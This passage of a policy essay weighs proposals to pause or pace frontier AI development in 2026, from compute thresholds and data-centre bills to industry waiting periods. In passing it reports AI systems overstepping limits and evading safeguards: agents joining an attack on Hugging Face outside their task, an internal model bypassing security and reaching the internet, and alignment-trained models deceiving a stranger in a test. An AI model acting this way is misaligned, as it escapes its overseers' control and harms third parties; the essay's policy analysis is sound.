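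The draft's assumption that it could focus its restrictions on training is out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, controls would also be needed on running models, which they considered more invasive. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code. That isn't full automation of research, but a government that adopted the 2025 text now would leave much more capable research tools in use than the drafters had in mind. It would probably have to restrict what companies do with the models they already have.

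### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for each token; many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. The rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 120 times the Strict Threshold, so the 2025 agreement would prohibit the run unless the technical body made an exception. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model the company could train under the threshold would have about 91 billion parameters and use 1.8 trillion tokens. Training that model would still require the inspectors' approval, since it would use a hundred times the compute of the lower threshold.

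If the company had finished the trillion-parameter model before the agreement began, it could keep the model but use at most 10²³ FLOP to train it further. By the same formula, that is enough for about 17 billion tokens, or less than a thousandth of the original training data. The company could still correct faults or adapt the model to a narrow task, but it couldn't train the model again on a similar scale.

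### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues assume, based on historical trends, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. After about four years and four months, a company could match the trillion-parameter model in the example without crossing the Strict Threshold.

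A treaty body could lower the threshold to compensate, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. It would have to shrink the permitted chip clusters at the same rate, so the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years and would soon cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for proposing restrictions on research.

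The threefold figure is far from certain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplied together, the gains are about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small runs but much more in large ones, so small experiments can understate progress at the frontier. This also lends some support to a cap, because innovations that help only above 10²⁴ FLOP would do little to undermine it.

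Data from OpenAI suggest that progress may recently have quickened. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which for n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

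Loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when training becomes more efficient, and a chart of loss against time doesn't separate the two, so it can't establish that training efficiency is improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The chart is consistent with this. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Measures of capability don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this discrepancy,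 that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Even a one-off jump in efficiency would be awkward for a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A yearly conference could easily miss such a change until developers had exploited it. Their draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change lasts beyond thirty days only if both the US and China agree. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the trillion-parameter model would fit under the Strict Threshold in just over two years instead of more than four.

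### Measuring loss instead

One response is to limit something closer to capability than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies compare their pretraining losses and use them in shared safety standards. He had voluntary limits in mind, but a government could write the same measure into a moratorium. Better algorithms and data would then count against the limit, because they lower the loss even when compute stays the same.

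A cap on pretraining loss would mostly miss the gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A cap would also encourage companies to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

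Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much AI would still improve under a cap on pretraining loss. Using 19 models that anyone can download, it estimated that capability among models with the same loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, against 13.3 for the best open models generally. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov cautions that it may not carry over. Companies might also cheat by making a model's loss artificially high. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

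Halving the speed might suit someone who wants pacing, but it isn't a moratorium. Whichever measure governments choose, they need a separate limit on post-training, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. That limit is also set in FLOP, so better methods would weaken it too.

### The data-centre bills

The moratorium bills in the US Congress would instead halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's companion bill reached the House on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress, says the bill covers facilities that develop or run AI at large scale, as well as those with very high power and cooling capacity. For the second group, it gives a threshold of 20 megawatts.

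The backers' motives are mixed. The U.S. Senate bill's first finding is about experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI, but at a press conference in November its House supporters talked about electricity prices, pollution and the strain on the grid. The halt would continue until Congress passed national rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). This mix of concerns can attract people who have never worried about superintelligence. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a data-centre moratorium after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

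A ban on building data centres would be slow to stop dangerous training. Training the trillion-parameter model takes about five weeks on 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, and a company that already has those chips could start the day after the bill became law. Even an existing 20-megawatt data centre could hold around 14,000 such chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, and they would reach the 2025 agreement's Strict Threshold in about two days. The bill would limit companies later, when they wanted more hardware for the next generation of models and could not build data centres for it anywhere in the country.

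By then some might have moved abroad. According to Modern Action's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill tries to prevent this by limiting exports of AI hardware to countries without similar safeguards. In March, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called the bill unlikely to advance. Its chances have improved a little since then. Democrats have won both chambers, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes several current and incoming members who want it passed. But both versions were still in committee when last reported, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump's administration has pushed for more data centres.

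### Who decides when it is over

The exit condition in the data-centre bill is fairly easy to check, because it depends on whether Congress has passed a law. It constrains Congress very little, though, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting it. A condition about safety addresses the reason for the halt but is harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether it has been met.

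A vote among researchers could certify the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, but someone would first have to decide who may vote and how much dissent is acceptable. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The other 62% were less worried or gave no such figure, but few people would call this result a consensus that such AI is safe. Many of the best-qualified voters also work for companies that would profit from resuming development.

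Naming a judge solves the problem only if the judge has no other stake in the decision. Miotti's agency would study how to control powerful AI and decide when to lift the ban, and the draft's wording suggests that it might also build the first superintelligence. Under the 2025 agreement, lasting changes to the thresholds need the consent of both the United States and China. Either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear of falling behind once the race resumed, and without agreement the halt continues. Alaga and Schuett's auditor has a much easier question to answer, which is whether one model now passes a set of tests.

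The stricter conditions may well be impossible to meet. Because the moratorium forbids building superintelligence, the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems as one test, but they also argue that much harder problems are likely to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a mistake. If so, no record with weaker systems could show with certainty that superintelligence would be safe, and a government that insisted on certainty would in effect make the ban permanent.

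PauseAI openly accepts that nobody should ever build such systems if the alignment problem turns out to have no solution. Scher and colleagues instead leave the exact exit conditions open to debate and expect leaders to weigh the risks of pauses of different lengths. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, even if governments later decide to end it sooner. The time would also be useful for addressing other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

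PauseAI's answer is consistent, but it defends a prohibition, which supporters of a temporary halt need not accept. The flexible answer keeps the halt temporary but makes ending it a political decision, in which scientists advise and governments choose how much risk to take. Defenders can then argue that stopping for too long is easier to correct than resuming too early. If governments stop for too long, people lose years of benefits, perhaps including medical treatments that would have saved lives, but leaders can still change course. If they resume too early and lose control of a superintelligence, they may get no second chance. For anyone who takes that danger seriously, this is a good reason to continue the halt by default and require a decision to resume.

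Counting compute would do less to sustain a long moratorium. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year for twenty years, which is unlikely, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to have the same effect, and a phone could perform that many operations in minutes. Over decades, a moratorium would therefore depend much more on whether governments could stop the research than on counting compute.

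## From pausing to pacing in 2026

The moratorium drafts came from researchers, campaigners and politicians outside the leading AI companies. In July 2026, employees of those companies made a much milder request. They asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, and set no threshold, duration or exit condition. Their employers then went further, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their own training.

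### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They said society "may need the option to buy time" but doesn't yet have the tools to do so.

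Someone could sign the text while believing that AI should, for now, go as fast as possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories wanted more than the text asked for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee signed and promised to make sure that "we don't pause forever".

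The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count by employer: 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. That was about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of DeepMind's, but the signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent.

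Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research already pointed to the need for such tools, while OpenAI expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future". According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Employees and managers were therefore petitioning the government together.

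Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the statement but thought it understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz replied that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop", and that the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately vague. Soares is right that the phrase can cover anything from a hacked company to human extinction, but people can agree that a way of slowing down would be useful without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

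### Work that stopped over the summer

The US government was already restricting frontier models when the statement appeared. Nolan reports that the Trump administration did so in June and July with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and forced the company to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers. These orders controlled who could use finished models but did not slow the automated research that worried the signatories.

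On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement training of its unreleased Astra models and put later training plans on hold, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy requires OpenAI to slow down in such a case. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

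This resembles the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a dangerous capability triggers a pause. But OpenAI was both the developer and the judge, and it was rewriting the framework at the time. Whatever its effect on safety, the pause didn't keep the model off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand was so heavy.

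Altman also told his staff that month that he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates another delay to September, after an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. This may be the same event as the August slowdown, for which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) gave much the same reason.

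### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for AI development to slow down now, a step the July statement had left for later. He wrote that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them how to make their successors safe. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step would not slow development by itself, but it would let outsiders confirm that a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, without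 waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement are "legally challenging" and would need government support, since competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the third step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, so he is asking China to cooperate on safety without offering to lift the restriction it presumably most wants removed.

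Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the two essays (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, disagreed.

### Governments and the leaked bill

Washington's first response, according to Parekh, was to call the whole thing a hoax. President Trump has also rejected international governance of AI, which both the July statement and Amodei's third step depend on. His administration has been more willing to deal directly with companies and with China. Six AI companies signed its voluntary accord on 29 September, and Amodei credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But signatories can drop voluntary controls without breaking the law. Amodei also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline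 with China for reporting AI incidents.

Elsewhere, Finland and Norway led a declaration by governments, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but neither the declaration nor his call binds American companies.

In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test is hard to reconcile with the September essay, because once officials could prove a catastrophe was imminent, they might have little time to prevent it. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise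 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The November principles

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, is tougher than the leaked bill on licensing, blocking powers and state laws. It outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
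- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** the law requires the access that Anthropic has already offered.
- **A speed limit:** a company must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing:** a company may not train or deploy a model beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

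The law would set minimum requirements, and states could go further in most areas. Complying with it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Amodei still rejects a pause, but the second and fifth principles could stop a lot of AI development. If a company's safety work fell behind, the company would have to stop training its next model until that work caught up. This would amount to a moratorium on one company at a time, but unlike under PauseAI's treaty, development would continue by default and stop only after somebody found a shortfall.

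Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Amodei describes as experiments. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's alignment and the security of model weights, the parameters a thief could use to run a model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

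### How much time a waiting period buys

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei says recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period sets a limit between the two. He suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic itself waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, though it may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

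The delay to capabilities research is shorter than the wait, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, they complete work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so they lose

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
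|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days lost | 12 | 18 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer barely worth commenting on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from loss of control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would halve to 42 days. The legal wait of 90 days would add 270 days on the same assumption, so the choice between 14 and 90 days matters a good deal.

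Amodei replies that 14 days is a small first step, which Anthropic may lengthen, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. The formula gives him some support, because the more the new model would have sped up research, the closer the loss comes to the full length of the wait. In a real runaway, where each model could otherwise build the next within days and older models contributed little, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, still far too many for anyone to examine properly, and a 90-day wait would allow at most about four.

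Neither version would satisfy the Future of Life Institute, because a speed limit would still let a company build superintelligence later, while the Institute's Statement would prohibit it until scientists and the public agree to it. Amodei's September essay had also not visibly slowed Anthropic by early November. A group found that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But the pretraining delay came later that month, and Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast".

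### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow".

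This proposal would put a ceiling on how far models get ahead of people, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast they improve. A ceiling is the stronger protection if it holds, since under a speed limit alone AI can eventually reach any level. But a ceiling requires an agreed measure of how much smarter than people a system is, which the perplexity scale OpenAI proposed a week earlier doesn't provide. A waiting period requires only a calendar and a way to identify which models advance the frontier.

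Google's and xAI's positions are less clear. Hassabis and Musk supported the September essay, and senior people at DeepMind signed the July statement. But agreeing with an essay does not require a company to give anything up, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have given up at least some weeks of work.

### Whether pacing serves the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. David Sacks, an investor and critic of AI regulation, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to burden its competitors.

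According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue or training costs. His answer addresses small start-ups but not the suspicion that a slower race would preserve the current ranking of the largest companies. The waiting period is better evidence that the proposal is not designed only to protect the leader. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leader has to wait while a company that is catching up may use its own weaker model immediately. The capability thresholds in the fifth principle are more open to the suspicion of protecting leading companies, because whoever helps to set them can influence whose models they block.

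Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay. The rise suggests investors thought the delay would cost little, though it doesn't show why Amodei chose it.

### The American lead

Many in Washington worry more about China than about Anthropic's motives. Amodei is also worried about China, and says one reason not to stop AI development is to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. He argues that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up the United States' lead, and he backs three bills to tighten export controls on chips.

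His own numbers make this difficult. He says the US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, which is why he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Yet in September he hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. The lead is too short for that, so either China has to slow down too, or export controls have to hold it back much further than they have so far. The first two steps of his plan could gain months on their own, but the full benefit he hopes for depends on the third, which he admits may be much harder to achieve.

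### Acting alone

Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) states its objection in its headline. The July signatories had already answered that if one company slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take its place. Anthropic partly conceded the objection with its November steps, but it won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do too. Häggström thinks this is morally indefensible. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

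Amodei thinks a company can do more good by staying in front and setting an example, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. If they are, the example doesn't make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence. In late November the idea in dispute got an acronym, SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it.

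Even the steps Anthropic has taken depend largely on its own judgement. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said the company will extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The embedded evaluators may be able to see how Anthropic reaches that decision, but under the present voluntary arrangement the company makes the decision itself.

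## Whether delay would reduce the danger

Even if every company and government complied with a halt or slowdown, people would be safer only if something improved enough in the meantime to outweigh what they lost by waiting. Supporters of delay expect progress in safety research, security, law and public deliberation. Critics doubt that safety research would advance much, and some think a pause would make powerful AI more dangerous when it came.

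### Work that takes time

Some of this work takes years however good the available AI is. Engineers have to replace vulnerable encryption one system at a time, and even with better AI, they must test each replacement before a bank relies on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. He notes that models which could hardly program four years earlier now do most of the programming at leading AI companies. A law that takes two years to pass may therefore regulate models that companies have already replaced. Public deliberation has the same difficulty, because people need time to learn what a system does before they can form an opinion of it.

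People disagree much more about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and calls companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a halt that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that it can proceed, which might take decades.

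None of them has a measurement to support these figures. The best evidence so far is OpenAI's hundredfold improvement in its experiments after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that safety work can reduce a known fault quickly. Nobody knows how long it would take to find faults that haven't appeared yet.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from it. He compares studying alignment in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The summer's incidents support this view. METR learned in six days how hundreds of agents had joined an attack outside their task, which nobody could have studied in GPT-4.

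People who wanted to stop earlier have some good answers. The 2023 letter asked for time to write safety protocols and set up regulators, and neither task requires a model that can deceive anyone. Three years later, employees of AI companies still had to ask Washington to help develop the tools for slowing down, although governments could have started on those without a pause. Waiting for more informative models is also dangerous, because the model from which researchers would learn the most about catastrophe may also cause one. Amodei's argument also doesn't establish when to stop. Next year's models will presumably be more informative than this year's, so a company could use the same reasoning each year to justify another year of progress.

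The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more worried about the political damage bad timing could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that people who sit through a pointless early pause may refuse a useful one later, and that people whose warnings are ignored may lose credibility. The second hasn't happened so far, since companies that ignored the letter in 2023 endorsed pacing in 2026.

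### Safety research without better models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed an AI pause in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that alignment research depends on feedback, in which researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well".

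Belrose's historical evidence comes from the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and so worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thinks they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed.

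This is weak evidence about a pause today. Nobody had built capable models before 2020, but a halt in December 2026 would leave researchers with models that can prove theorems and organise attacks. A critic commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* also notes that several people had disputed whether alignment research needs larger models.

The events of 2026 support Belrose's point about feedback, because more capable models revealed faults that GPT-4 was too weak to show, but they give less support to her optimism. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, since the training algorithm adjusts the whole network and such a plan wouldn't help the network score well. Commenters replied that a model might learn to behave well only in situations like its training, and that researchers couldn't reliably detect the difference. In the British test, models with alignment training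 still tried to deceive a stranger.

A long pause could bring her problem back, though. Researchers would solve the easiest problems first, and after several years they might have little more to learn from the models of 2026.

### The overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused improvements that builds up during a pause. Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals would stop the training of larger models but let chipmakers keep improving their hardware. If the trend from 2006 to 2021 continued, computing performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, making AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. When the pause ended, companies could use all of these gains at once. She considers sudden jumps the source of almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, because people would have no time to correct one system before a far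 more capable one replaced it.

Training methods could improve much faster than hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, five years of research would make training 243 times as efficient, while cheaper chips would add a factor of only 4. Together they would make a training run of a given cost about 970 times as effective. If efficiency only doubles each year, which is closer to what Patel and Han measured, the combined factor would be 128.

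These calculations assume that researchers keep making discoveries at the old rate without new frontier models to test them on. That is doubtful, since many innovations help little in small training runs. The assumption also fits badly with Belrose's first objection. She calls alignment and capabilities research "almost inseparable", so if one can progress for years without larger models, the other probably can too. If neither can, there will be far fewer new ideas at the end of the pause than the calculations assume.

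OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining since February 2026 may be a small natural example of an overhang, if it came from two years of stored-up research. But measures of capability didn't show the same break, so stored-up progress in training may not always produce an equally sudden change in what models can do.

Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limits in stages. The commenter who challenged Belrose agreed that a fast takeoff becomes more likely if governments pause AI and then remove every limit at once, but suggested doubling a compute threshold each year, which would spread a 16-fold improvement over four years. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage such a careful schedule, and notes that the hardware available for training would still improve faster than without a pause. The 2025 agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would address the cause of the jump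 by restricting chips and research as well as training, but it would be much more intrusive.

### The costs of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom mainly objects that people calling for a pause treat a world with this many deaths as a safe baseline. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, list slower access to AI's benefits among its drawbacks.

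The number of lives at stake depends on what governments stop. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, people could keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for medical technology. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. But if cures arrive ten years after superintelligence, postponing superintelligence by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

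Another risk is that a temporary ban would become permanent. Full compliance makes this more likely, because no country would continue development and no rival would be catching up. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, since they could decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. They would also tend not to be very old or very ill, so they would personally have less to lose from another postponement.

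Belrose opposes even a global pause that everyone obeyed, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett and Scher partly concede this. They rate their halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a bad regime. They rate none of the alternatives better on lock-in, and an American race for dominance worse. International controls on nuclear and chemical weapons haven't produced a world tyranny, but a decades-long ban on AI research would probably interfere more with ordinary science and business than those controls do.

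### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes people richer at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 2%, the left side is 12%, and society should shut the AI down at once. With a risk of 1%, it should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

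How long society should run the AI depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the two risk figures.

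The second model has a single, immediate risk, and Jones uses the model to calculate the highest risk worth accepting. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, and discounts the future by 1% a year.

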